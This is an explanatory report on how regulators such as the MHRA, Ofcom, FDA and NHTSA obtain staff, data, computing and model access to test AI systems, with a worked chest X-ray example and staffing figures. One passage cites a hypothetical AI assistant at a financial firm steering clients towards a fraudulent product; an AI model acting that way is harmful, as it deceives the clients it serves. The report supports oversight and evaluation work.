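# Shared government computing, testing facilities and technical staff for sector regulators that oversee AI

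## What does a regulator need in order to test an AI system?

A sector regulator is a public body that enforces rules in one field or on one kind of harm, such as a medicines agency, banking supervisor, aviation authority or equality commission. Most are older than modern AI and now encounter it in the things they already oversee, such as a hospital's scanning software, a bank's lending decisions or a chatbot on a social network. To judge such a system, a regulator often has to test it, which takes specialists, data, computing power and access to the system. Few regulators have all of these, so governments have tried to supply them jointly, through agreements between agencies, national laboratories, shared teams of engineers, AI safety institutes and European testing facilities.

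### Why existing regulators oversee AI

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in leaving AI to existing regulators. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 with remits that touch AI, and none dedicated to it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued in an April 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the law should mostly apply at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model may draft letters for a solicitor and summarise notes for a surgeon, but the dangers and the relevant law differ between these uses, and there is already a regulator that knows hospitals.

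Three of these regulators described their remits to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act on AI only where someone uses it in a sector Ofcom regulates, such as broadcasting or online platforms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers personal data in every industry, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. Ofcom's witness used "sectoral" only for bodies like Ofcom, but "sector regulator" here includes all three because each has a limited remit and encounters AI within it.

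Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, disliked the arrangement. She compared AI to pharmaceuticals, which are useful, profitable, capable of great damage, and subject to their own regulator in every developed country. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the comparison was central, because governments can leave AI to each sector if it resembles electricity but may need a separate authority if it resembles a drug. The committee agreed with Chakrabarti. Its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that no single body coordinates the many regulators, that people harmed in the gaps between them may get no redress, and that Britain needs an AI Bill and a new regulator.

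The government has not agreed. Its reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, and the government has no timetable for a Bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, again defended sector-based oversight and rejected mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The dispute makes only a limited difference to testing, because a new AI regulator would still have to find out whether a particular product works in a particular hospital, and would need the same people and equipment as existing regulators to do it.

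Regulators also use AI themselves, for instance to sort complaints, but the subject here is the regulation of AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, based on interviews across UK regulators, distinguishes "Regulation of AI" from "AI for Regulation" and finds regulators unready for both. The two overlap in practice because the same data scientists tend to do both jobs.

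### One test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses a system that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the top of the radiologists' list. The software company that sells the system built it on a general-purpose model, a large AI model that can do many kinds of task. Another firm owns that model and runs it on its own servers. The hospital buys new X-ray machines. Soon afterwards, two patients with collapsed lungs wait for hours because the system ranked their images as routine, and the hospital reports this to the medical-device regulator.

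To act on a general worry that the system is unreliable, the regulator needs to turn it into a specific question that device law allows it to ask. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has to ensure that devices work and are acceptably safe, so it might ask whether the system misses more collapsed lungs with the new machines than its manufacturer states, and whether the difference is large enough to make it unsafe. Device law may not cover the system, however. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that MHRA guidance excludes from the device rules any software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review. Many other AI products are in Class I, where manufacturers classify their own devices. The National Commission, an independent body that the MHRA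 set up in 2025, found that this leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks.

The regulator also needs access to the system, and no single party holds all of it. The hospital has the images and the logs, the software company has the instructions and settings that turn the model into a product, and the developer has the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a very similar split in an example where an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Of the three investigators in the example, the outside regulator typically has the least access. It sees the system's inputs and outputs, and needs the provider's cooperation for anything more. The regulator may lack the power to compel that cooperation.

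The test also needs X-rays that resemble the hospital's own in their patients, new machines and mix of trivial and serious cases. Radiologists who have not seen the system's answers must first decide what each image shows. A manufacturer's own figures are a poor substitute. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that the Epic sepsis model, which many hospitals used to spot a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. Regulators rarely own suitable test images, and patient confidentiality limits what a hospital can share. If the images have to pass through the developer's servers, the developer may also train on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often decline to promise that they will not train on evaluation data. A model that has trained on the test images will do misleadingly well on them next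 time.

Someone has to design the test before anyone looks at the results. That means deciding how many extra missed cases would count as unsafe, and whether to compare the software with the old machines, the manufacturer's claim or a radiologist working alone. The design depends on the software's job. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a set of test cases from lung medicine, recommends validating software that drafts follow-up instructions differently from software that interprets CT scans. It also recommends starting live tests in "silent" mode, where the system reads real images but nobody uses its answers to treat patients. This work takes a clinician, a statistician and an engineer who can talk to one another, and a small regulator may employ none of them.

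The regulator also needs secure computers that can hold patient images, and it must test the exact version and settings that the hospital uses. The hardware can also affect the results. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that ordinary capability tests do not establish whether the same image gets the same prediction once a model moves to a different computing environment. A laboratory that runs the X-ray system on its own servers therefore has to check that the move has not changed the predictions. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the regulator needs less equipment but depends on the developer's service.

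Analysts have to separate the results by condition, machine and patient group, because an average can hide the problem the regulator is looking for. A system that gets 97% of all X-rays right may still miss a third of collapsed lungs, because collapsed lungs are rare. The analysts then have to check whether any difference could be due to chance. Finding the cause takes longer, and staff time usually runs short here, because each possible cause needs its own test. The fault may lie in the model, in the software that converts images from the new machines, or in the rule that turns a score into "urgent".

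A regulator needs a written record of the test to defend the result if the manufacturer disputes it. The record has to give the version, settings, dates, images, outputs and the people who handled them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update a model without notice and make an earlier result impossible to reproduce. An outside tester can save the inputs, outputs, times and stated version number, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliably proving which version was running as an unsolved problem.

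Finally, the regulator decides whether to do nothing, warn other hospitals, require a repair, or take the product off the market. It may again lack the power to act. The National Commission asked for stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), and the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The regulator may also lack time, since the manufacturer may have replaced the version that failed if the test took eight months. To address this, the Commission proposed monitoring AI devices throughout their working life instead of approving them once at the start.

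### What each level of access can show

Testers classify access to an AI system as black-box, white-box or grey-box. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access extends to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and everything that happens inside it. "Grey-box" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to the records of a deployed product without the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the internals. The table shows how both meanings apply to the X-ray system.

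| What the tester can reach | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the installed product (black-box) | How often the product misses a collapsed lung on a given set of images | Why it misses them |
| The underlying model with safeguards reduced (still black-box) | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How the finished product behaves |
| Logs, instructions and settings (grey-box for Dehghantanha and Homayoun) | Whether the fault lies in the software around the model | Whether the model has a flaw of its own |
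| Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible answer (grey-box for Charnock and colleagues) | How narrowly the model chose a wrong answer; steadier estimates | What in its training led to the error |
| Weights and full internals (white-box) | Which internal features drive the error, and whether further training removes it | Which patients the training data left out |
| Training data, source code and internal test results ("outside-the-box" in *Frontier AI Auditing*) | Whether the developer used images from similar machines, and whether it knew of the weakness | How the product performs in this hospital |

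Charnock and colleagues argue that testers need information about a model and enough time to test it, as well as access to the model itself. They found that outside evaluators of the most advanced models usually get days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in capability might require grey-box access with substantial information. White-box access with comprehensive information would apply when the decision to release depends on the result.

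That ladder suits a search for dangerous abilities that a model may have but has not yet shown. A device regulator, by contrast, needs only black-box access to the installed version and a good set of images to learn whether the X-ray system misses collapsed lungs, and the weights would add little. If the system does miss them, the logs are probably the best place to start looking for the cause. The regulator needs deeper access when the fault lies in the model itself, but *Frontier AI Auditing* describes such access as rare and controlled by the developer.

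### Testing a model and testing a product

The Joint Committee on Human Rights divides AI systems into those that perform one specific task and generative systems, which developers build on a broad "foundation model" that can serve many purposes. With a single-purpose X-ray reader, the model and the product are nearly the same thing, so testing the model is close to testing the product. In the hospital's system, the model is only one part of what affects the patient. The image conversion, the company's instructions, the cut-off for "urgent", the worklist and a tired radiologist can each change the outcome even if the model stays the same.

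Most published scores measure models, typically on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) combines five medical benchmarks into one ranking, and the top model overall did not lead on tasks for healthcare professionals or on reasoning. The ranking can help a hospital narrow its choice, but the chosen model still needs validation in the setting where staff will use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four studies that found a large gap between performance in evaluation and in deployment. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions rather than badly made benchmarks. For example, a benchmark may assume one clear question, while real patients ask several muddled ones. If this explanation is right, a higher score on the same benchmark will not close the gap.

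A careful trial in one hospital will not reveal that the underlying model can help an attacker break into computer networks, and medical device law gives the regulator no reason to look. AISI looks for such capabilities, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

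Still, model tests can be useful to a device regulator. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, observes that foundation models cut across all sectors, which makes them awkward for regulators that each oversee one. The model used in the X-ray system may also be used in a lender's software and a therapy chatbot. If it works badly for some group of people, three regulators could each spend months discovering the same flaw. One shared test of the model could show all three where to look, though each would then have to check the product in its own sector.

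### When a test is of use, and how far an arrangement has got

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that produces evidence about what the system does, how well it works and for whom, and how it fails. A regulator can use the results only if they address a question within its remit, are ready in time, are documented well enough to rely on, and reach the regulator.

A technically good test can still fail any of these requirements. An expert study of whether the hospital's underlying model can write malicious code is not relevant to medical device law. A sound report on the X-ray system comes too late if the manufacturer has already withdrawn that version. An accuracy figure without a version number will not hold up when the manufacturer's lawyers challenge it. A laboratory that tests under a confidentiality agreement with the developer may find the fault and be unable to tell the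 regulator.

Shared arrangements differ a good deal in how far they have come, and a four-stage scale helps to compare them.

- *Announced*: a government has promised the arrangement. The National Commission recommended "L-plate" authorisations, which would let new medical AI models into use under close supervision, and the government accepted the idea in October 2026 along with the rest.
- *Operating*: staff are in post and doing the work. The ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had run sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under its supervision, for five years.
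- *Has produced results*: a test has ended in findings. A shared laboratory would reach this stage on the day it reported how many collapsed lungs the X-ray system missed.
- *Results used in a regulatory decision*: the regulator relied on the findings. It might restrict the X-ray system because of the laboratory's report, or read the report and leave the system on the market.

Outsiders can easily miss the final stage, because a regulator may settle a case without publishing its reasons. A lack of public evidence that anyone used a result therefore does not prove that nobody did.

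Five kinds of shared arrangement have enough of a record to compare:

- Under an interagency agreement, one government body does technical work for another, usually for payment and sometimes with a secondment, the temporary loan of an employee.
- National laboratories are public research and measurement centres whose scientists, test equipment and large computers a regulator can call on.
- A shared technical team is a government unit of engineers and data scientists that works for several regulators, as France's PEReN does for bodies that oversee digital platforms.
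- AI safety and security institutes evaluate advanced models for government. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until a renaming in 2026 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- European Union testing structures pool facilities and expertise for the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules.

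## How large is the shortage of staff, money and equipment?

How much a regulator needs shared computing, testing facilities or technical staff depends on what it already has. At its hearing on 4 February 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission what would make AI easier to regulate, and they gave very different answers about resources.

Andrew Breeze said that Ofcom's biggest difficulty was the pace of change, and that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it. Ofcom employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, though Breeze did not say whether the 60 are among the 100. William Malcolm of the ICO said that it could always use more money but worked "within the envelope we have". Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said that lack of resources was a significant problem.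 The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and was the same at the time of the hearing. It expected a small cost-of-living rise in the next financial year. Only Stephenson described lack of money as a significant problem, although Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* presents it as a complaint the regulators shared.

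Stephenson called the freeze a 35% cut over ten years but did not give the calculation. A frozen budget loses 35% of its buying power when prices rise by about 54%, so the figure probably covers the whole period since 2012. The commission also took on more work in that time, including gender pay gap reporting. If one AI specialist cost £100,000 a year in salary and overheads, Ofcom's 60 would cost £6 million a year, about a third of the EHRC's entire budget.

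The EHRC has the legal power to examine the data behind a system if its results look discriminatory, but Stephenson said the difficulty was having the capacity to do so. Her example of a biased system was the face-matching algorithm for the police national database, which had false match rates of up to 9.9% for black women, according to a Home Office report of November 2025. She also named social security as an area where the EHRC would do more if it could. The tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63% of those cases the claimants had not left permanently.

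When the government asked regulators to apply a set of general AI principles, the EHRC replied that it would need extra resources and had received none, according to Local Government Lawyer. In early 2025 the government promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its next spending review, but Stephenson told the committee that it held no such discussion with the EHRC.

### What financial supervisors report

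Surveys of financial supervisors cover far more regulators than the committee's hearing did, but they measure each one less well. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, which studies the technology that supervisors use in their own work, worked with the company Digital Transformation Solutions to survey 148 supervisors, and published the results in December 2025. According to an S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, 56% of these supervisors had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Digital Transformation Solutions, which also contributed to the article, owns a platform for government technology, so it has some interest in supervisors believing that they are behind.

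The other large survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), for which 130 central banks and other financial authorities filled in an online questionnaire between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 24% of those that answered the question collected data on how firms use AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Just 16% collected data on model risks and 5% on discrimination and bias. Investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments tied with clearer guidance as the authorities' top priority for AI oversight, chosen by 79% of them but only 44% of financial firms. Most authorities also reported constraints on monitoring AI in the industry, mainly too little expertise or money, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*.

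Both surveys rely on authorities' assessments of themselves. A supervisor that has never tried to test a lending model may feel more confident than one that tried and failed, and a supervisor that hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Participation was also voluntary, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that institutions already engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. If so, the real shortage is worse than the answers suggest.

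The centre's results are also weak evidence about the United States, since only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America. Of the 130, 79 are in emerging and developing economies. A World Bank manager said at the launch that authorities in such economies often lack the data and skills to use AI, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The two surveys probably reached many of the same authorities, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

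Some of the centre's figures concern authorities' use of AI in their own work, for example to spot market abuse. The obstacles they named included lack of training (48%), lack of talent (47%) and lack of technology and infrastructure (45%). The Alan Turing Institute calls such use "AI for regulation", as distinct from "regulation of AI", but the same shortages hold back both. Of the authorities surveyed, 46% used no cloud computing and 24% used no foundation models. Such an authority would probably have to borrow or rent equipment to run a large model itself, though it could still test a bank's system on the bank's own computers.

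### Staff losses in the United States

Official headcounts are a firmer measure for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, which investigates defects in cars, including in Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026). They count full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the week count as one. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September.

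| Fiscal year | NHTSA | Federal Aviation Administration | Office of the Secretary of Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 646 | 43,089 | 1,512 |
| 2023 | 751 | 43,258 | 1,665 |
| 2024 | 848 | 43,152 | 1,871 |
| 2025 | 762 | 43,604 | 1,870 |
| 2026 | 590 | 43,331 | 1,763 |
| 2027 (requested) | 544 | 44,313 | 2,228 |

NHTSA's staff grew by 31% in two years and then shrank by 30% in the next two, leaving it smaller than in 2022. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists 782 staff for 2025 instead of 762, which makes the 2026 fall 25% instead of 23%.

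Part of the further fall in staff in the 2027 request comes from the department moving support work, such as information technology, procurement and human resources, into the Secretary's office. The move also helps explain why NHTSA's payments for central services, shown in the last column, would rise from $46 million to $119 million. It explains little of the earlier drop to 590 staff, because the department did not expect to move much of this work until late in fiscal 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the main vehicle-safety account shrank by 10%, from $223 million to $200 million, but the number of staff it paid for fell by 19%.

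Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had cut no safety-critical employees (Insurance Journal, 2025). He also said it would rehire in some areas if needed (Allwork.Space, 2025). The 2027 budget request includes a good deal of hiring, mostly of air traffic controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration. It doesn't rebuild NHTSA's staff, even though NHTSA plans to expand its exemption programme for automated vehicles and process applications faster.

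Auditors have published little about how the cuts affected NHTSA's work. The transport department's inspector general issued 22 audit reports between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them on NHTSA, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised more than 1,000 that use AI or machine learning. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Invest in FDA's Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* reports that agency leaders have worried that the FDA lacks the expertise and time to assess incoming technologies. They began exploring a network of "assurance laboratories", possibly in university hospitals, to help check AI products. Critics objected that the large institutions involved would have conflicts of interest and would not understand conditions in other kinds of hospital. The FDA already lets manufacturers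 send some device applications to accredited organisations for a first review, but that programme has struggled to deliver consistent, high-quality reviews or to reduce the agency's workload.

### Why regulators cannot fill the gap

The EHRC's main problem is a frozen budget, which leaves no money for more posts, so faster recruitment would not help much. Ofcom is better placed because it can charge the companies it regulates, while the EHRC depends on a government grant.

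The effect of pay on the shortage is harder to isolate. Regulators want the same data scientists as the companies they oversee, and those companies can usually offer more. Even so, 41% of the financial institutions in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey named lack of talent as an obstacle, compared with 47% of regulators, according to FStech. Higher salaries might therefore help one regulator while leaving another short of staff. These figures do not show how often regulators lost candidates because they offered too little or hired too slowly, or how often they found nobody suitable at any salary.

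In 2025, American agencies faced a more basic obstacle than slow hiring, because presidential directives restricted recruitment for most positions. Agencies also shrank by paying people to resign or retire, laying people off, and dismissing employees on probation, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. None of these methods targets the skills that an agency can best spare. Dismissing people on probation removes recent recruits, who include many of the AI specialists at an agency that has just started hiring them. Early retirement removes people with long experience in their sector, such as knowledge of how cars fail.

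NHTSA was vulnerable to staff losses. It had grown quickly in the two years before the February 2025 cuts, and an older GAO review, described in FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety*, found nearly a third of its engineers eligible to retire within five years. In those cuts, the Department of Government Efficiency, the government's cost-cutting team, fired about 30 NHTSA employees. Many of them worked in the office that assesses the risks of self-driving cars, according to The Verge, which cited the Financial Times. Losing a few people can matter a great deal in a small specialist office, even if the agency's total headcount hardly changes.

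The transport department may not know exactly which skills it lacks. In the older review, GAO found that the department had surveyed only the cybersecurity staff who protect its own networks, so it could not tell whether it had the cybersecurity skills to oversee automated vehicles. In June 2026, GAO reported that the department still had not consistently assessed or addressed skills and staffing gaps in its most important jobs.

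### Do regulators have enough for their remits?

Some officials say that they do. In February 2025 an NHTSA spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the agency had kept the positions critical to its mission and was "considerably larger today than it was four years ago". The claim about size was reasonable at the time, at least compared with 2022, the first year in the table, but it no longer holds, because NHTSA had 646 staff in 2022 and 590 in 2026. Duffy's claim about safety-critical employees is harder to test, because it depends on whether people who assess self-driving cars count as safety-critical.

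A larger staff would not have solved all of NHTSA's problems. The inspector general examined 35 of its investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines, according to Motor1. NHTSA aimed to finish a preliminary investigation within 120 days and a full engineering analysis within a year. The auditors also found that it did not consistently document its information. Both problems existed well before the cuts, and new recruits would need better procedures.

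A better argument that regulators have enough resources is that they do not have to test everything themselves. Ofcom estimates that it oversees about 150,000 online services, or 2,500 for each of its AI experts, so it could never examine them all closely. It concentrates on the riskiest and expects companies to assess their own risks. The ICO is gaining the power to require technical reports from outside experts at the expense of the company under investigation. That could save the ICO a lot of money, though it would still need staff who can ask for the right test and recognise a bad one.

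This approach works only if companies have evidence to hand over. The most common answer among financial authorities in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, given by 38%, was that the regulated firm has primary responsibility for AI. But 65% of the firms that answered a question about bias did not monitor their AI models for it. A supervisor who suspects that a lender's model discriminates may therefore find no company test to review, and will have to get somebody to run one.

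## What can a regulator obtain through an agreement with another agency?

An American regulator that cannot run a test itself can pay another part of the government to run it, usually under the Economy Act, a 1932 law that lets the head of one agency order goods or services from another. Under separate rules, a regulator can also borrow a specialist for a year or two and direct the specialist's work.

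### How an order works

Suppose the FDA had to investigate the X-ray system from the earlier example and wanted a government laboratory to test it. The Economy Act would allow the order on four conditions:

- The FDA has money available for the work.
- Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
- The laboratory can do the work itself or hire a contractor to do it.
- The FDA's head decides that a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply.

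If the laboratory plans to use a contractor, the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), also apply. The FAR section *The Economy Act* would require FDA officials to put their reasons in writing and get approval from a contracting officer or another designated official. Agencies use the Economy Act only when no more specific law covers the transaction.

The two agencies then agree on a statement of work, which sets out the task, the effort it needs, the likely cost and what the laboratory will deliver. For the X-ray system, it might specify the software version, the number of images, how many radiologists should read each one, and a date for the report. If the FDA forgets to ask for separate results for each type of X-ray machine, it may receive only an overall average and have to pay for further analysis.

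The FDA can pay in advance or when the work is done. If it pays in advance, it pays an estimate, and the two agencies later adjust the sum to the actual cost. The laboratory cannot make a profit. It also cannot offer a discount, even to a regulator with a small budget. According to *Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services*, an old Commerce Department guide, the laboratory has to recover its full costs, including indirect ones, and no law allows a waiver.

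An agency can lose money left unspent on an order when the fiscal year ends, because Congress provides much of its funding for a single year. Suppose the FDA used such funding in June to order a $500,000 test from another agency's laboratory, and the laboratory had spent or committed only $200,000 by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The other $300,000 would no longer be reserved for the test, and the FDA generally could not spend it on new work because it would have expired. Money that Congress has made available for several years is safer for a long test.

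### Borrowing a specialist

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff temporarily with state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some other nonprofit organisations. An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their original employer for at least 12 months, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The federal personnel office, OPM, says assignments can also be part-time, so the FDA could borrow a university statistician for two days a week. The two employers negotiate how to split the cost.

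Ordinary companies are not on the list, so a regulator cannot use the Act to borrow an engineer from an AI developer. The Act also does not cover loans between two federal agencies, which use an arrangement called a detail. HHS, the FDA's parent department, needs OPM's approval before it details someone from a post outside the normal civil-service hiring system to a post inside it.

Few agencies borrow many people from outside. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) covered the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. GAO chose these four because they seemed likely to use the programme often, but borrowed staff made up less than 1% of their civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020. The agencies had used the programme to bring in leading scientists for complex technical projects, and liked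 its flexibility and low cost. None of the four is mainly a regulator. OPM did not have complete figures for the rest of the government and rejected GAO's recommendation to collect them, so the number of AI specialists regulators have borrowed this way is unknown.

A borrowed specialist is useful when the regulator does not yet know what to ask. The same statistician can help frame the question, then check a manufacturer's data and later design a test, without a new statement of work for each task. However, the statistician eventually leaves, and may have research funding from companies that the regulator oversees. The agencies that GAO reviewed checked candidates for conflicts of interest.

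### The laboratory that the FDA and Veterans Affairs announced

On 30 October 2024 Shereef Elnahal, then head of health care at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), announced a joint AI laboratory with the FDA. The two agencies had an agreement and expected to settle the details in about six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA announces creation of new AI testing ground with FDA* (2024). Companies and federal agencies would test their products in a virtual laboratory, on VA data kept apart from the live hospital systems. Elnahal wanted the laboratory to test a wide range of products, including diagnostic tools and software that listens to consultations, according to MeriTalk.

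The VA was a sensible host. It runs the country's largest health system, with 9 million veterans and 170 medical centres (Akin Gump, *FDA And Department Of Veteran Affairs Set To Launch Virtual Lab*, 2024). It also uses a lot of AI, with 367 systems in its latest inventory (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*, 2026). The FDA has no patients of its own, so a partner with scans, medical records and clinicians could supply much of what it lacks.

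The plan had limits as designed. Veterans are older than the general population and mostly men, so a good result on their records would provide little evidence about how a product performs for children and not enough about how it performs for women. Elnahal also spoke of "inviting" developers to bring their products, so a company that suspected a fault in its X-ray software could decline, and the FDA would still need its ordinary legal powers to find out about the fault.

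The laboratory probably never opened. Elnahal announced it six days before a presidential election and tied its work to the principles in President Biden's executive order on AI. Akin doubted at the time that the plan would continue after Donald Trump's return, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No opening date, budget or test result seems to have been published since then, and the announcement did not make clear who would pay. The laboratory has therefore only reached "announced" on the four-stage scale.

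The FDA still needs something like it. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026). One idea is to require some of these devices to demonstrate competence in the clinical tasks they are meant for (PYMNTS, *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Somebody would have to write those tests and find patient data for them, and the VA would be an obvious partner.

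The two agencies had already tried a simpler arrangement. Under a September 2022 agreement, FDA staff were to work beside VA staff at the VA Ventures Innovation Institute in Seattle, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA, FDA work together to accelerate medical device innovation* (2022). FDA staff would work on methods for judging the benefits and risks of new products, and VA staff would provide clinical context and train developers. The agreement covered medical technology in general and was meant to produce standard test methods that developers could use while designing a product.

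The Seattle plan moved FDA staff to the VA, whereas the later laboratory would have brought products to the VA's data. Moving staff is easier to start because it doesn't require a secure copy of patient records or a procedure for admitting companies' software. Its effects are harder to see from outside, since an FDA reviewer might come back from Seattle much better at judging AI devices without publishing a report. No results from the Seattle agreement seem to be public either, so the available evidence supports only a status of "announced" for it too, though a few staff sharing an office are more likely than a laboratory to have operated unnoticed.

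### Volpe's work for the vehicle-safety regulator

The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is much better documented. It is part of the Department of Transportation but gets no money directly from Congress. Its funding comes from fees paid by the organizations that commission its work, which it calls sponsors and which include the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Nearly 85% of its work comes from within the department, according to the Volpe Center's *Our Sponsors*.

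Congress gave Volpe its own law, so its agreements do not fall under the Economy Act, which removes some of the obstacles. According to the Department of Transportation's *Guidance for Contracts Offices*, from about 2007, a sponsor in the department does not have to prepare the written justification or return unspent money at the end of the year. An agreement can run for up to five years, and the sponsor gets back any money left when the project ends.

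The Volpe Center publishes its prices in unusual detail. It bases them on a typical employee who earns $68.63 an hour and receives another $47.35 in benefits. Overheads such as buildings, lawyers and computing add 69.67%, bringing the hourly cost to $196.78. A charge for services shared across the department raises it to about $205. At that rate, three analysts who each spent 900 hours on a project, or roughly half a year, would cost about $555,000, excluding test cars and track rental.

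Five surface transport agencies in the department committed $50.5 million to Volpe in fiscal 2022, or 13% of their research funding, according to GAO's *Surface Transportation* (2024). The rest went to universities, businesses and other organisations. Officials told GAO that they chose Volpe for its expertise and speed, and because government employees should do certain kinds of work. NHTSA has long relied on Volpe's staff as its main technical resource for writing fuel-economy rules.

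Volpe has also worked on automated driving. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) is a study NHTSA paid Volpe to do on how technology that keeps a car in the middle of its lane could fail. The team studied a generic system and did not test any manufacturer's car. They also searched NHTSA's records for problems on real roads. According to the appendices NHTSA published, they found no recalls directly attributable to lane-keeping or lane-centring systems and only 12 relevant complaints from owners. That is a very small base, given that NHTSA screens more than 30,000 complaints a year, though the feature was still new.

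The team worked from July 2015 to October 2016, and NHTSA published the study in August 2018, 22 months later. That delay matters little for a general account of what can go wrong, but it would make a test of a particular software version almost useless.

In a more recent project, Volpe studied the security of self-driving trucks that ask a remote human for help when they get stuck. In the hypothetical system it examined, the human marks points on a route and the truck drives itself along them. The team identified more than 90 scenarios that could threaten the system and 24 possible protections, according to the Volpe Center's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). It delivered a final draft in January 2025 to the department's office for intelligent transport, with technical support from the truck-safety regulator.

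Both projects produced results, but neither evaluated an actual product, and no regulator seems to have relied on them in a public decision. The results could still have helped. A list of 90 ways to attack a truck is a good starting point for a test, and it may influence what officials ask manufacturers even if published decisions don't show it.

NHTSA gets much of its research on automated driving from other organizations. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described work on test tracks that mix real and virtual objects, and on recorders that independently log what happens on a trip. It was still finishing what it called "introductory research" into the AI techniques used in vehicles and ways to validate them. The report does not name Volpe. According to NHTSA, one of the larger recent projects examined how 81 vehicle-safety standards could apply to automated vehicles. The Virginia Tech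 Transportation Institute (VTTI) hosts the project's website, *FMVSS Considerations for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Volpe's breath-testing laboratory

Volpe's best example of a test that leads to a regulatory decision involves devices that measure alcohol on a driver's breath, not AI. NHTSA keeps lists of approved devices and adds only those that pass. Volpe's laboratory is the only one designated to run all the required tests, and it uses robots that reproduce the temperature, moisture and flow of human breath. Between 90% and 95% of devices fail at first, and their manufacturers have to fix them and try again.

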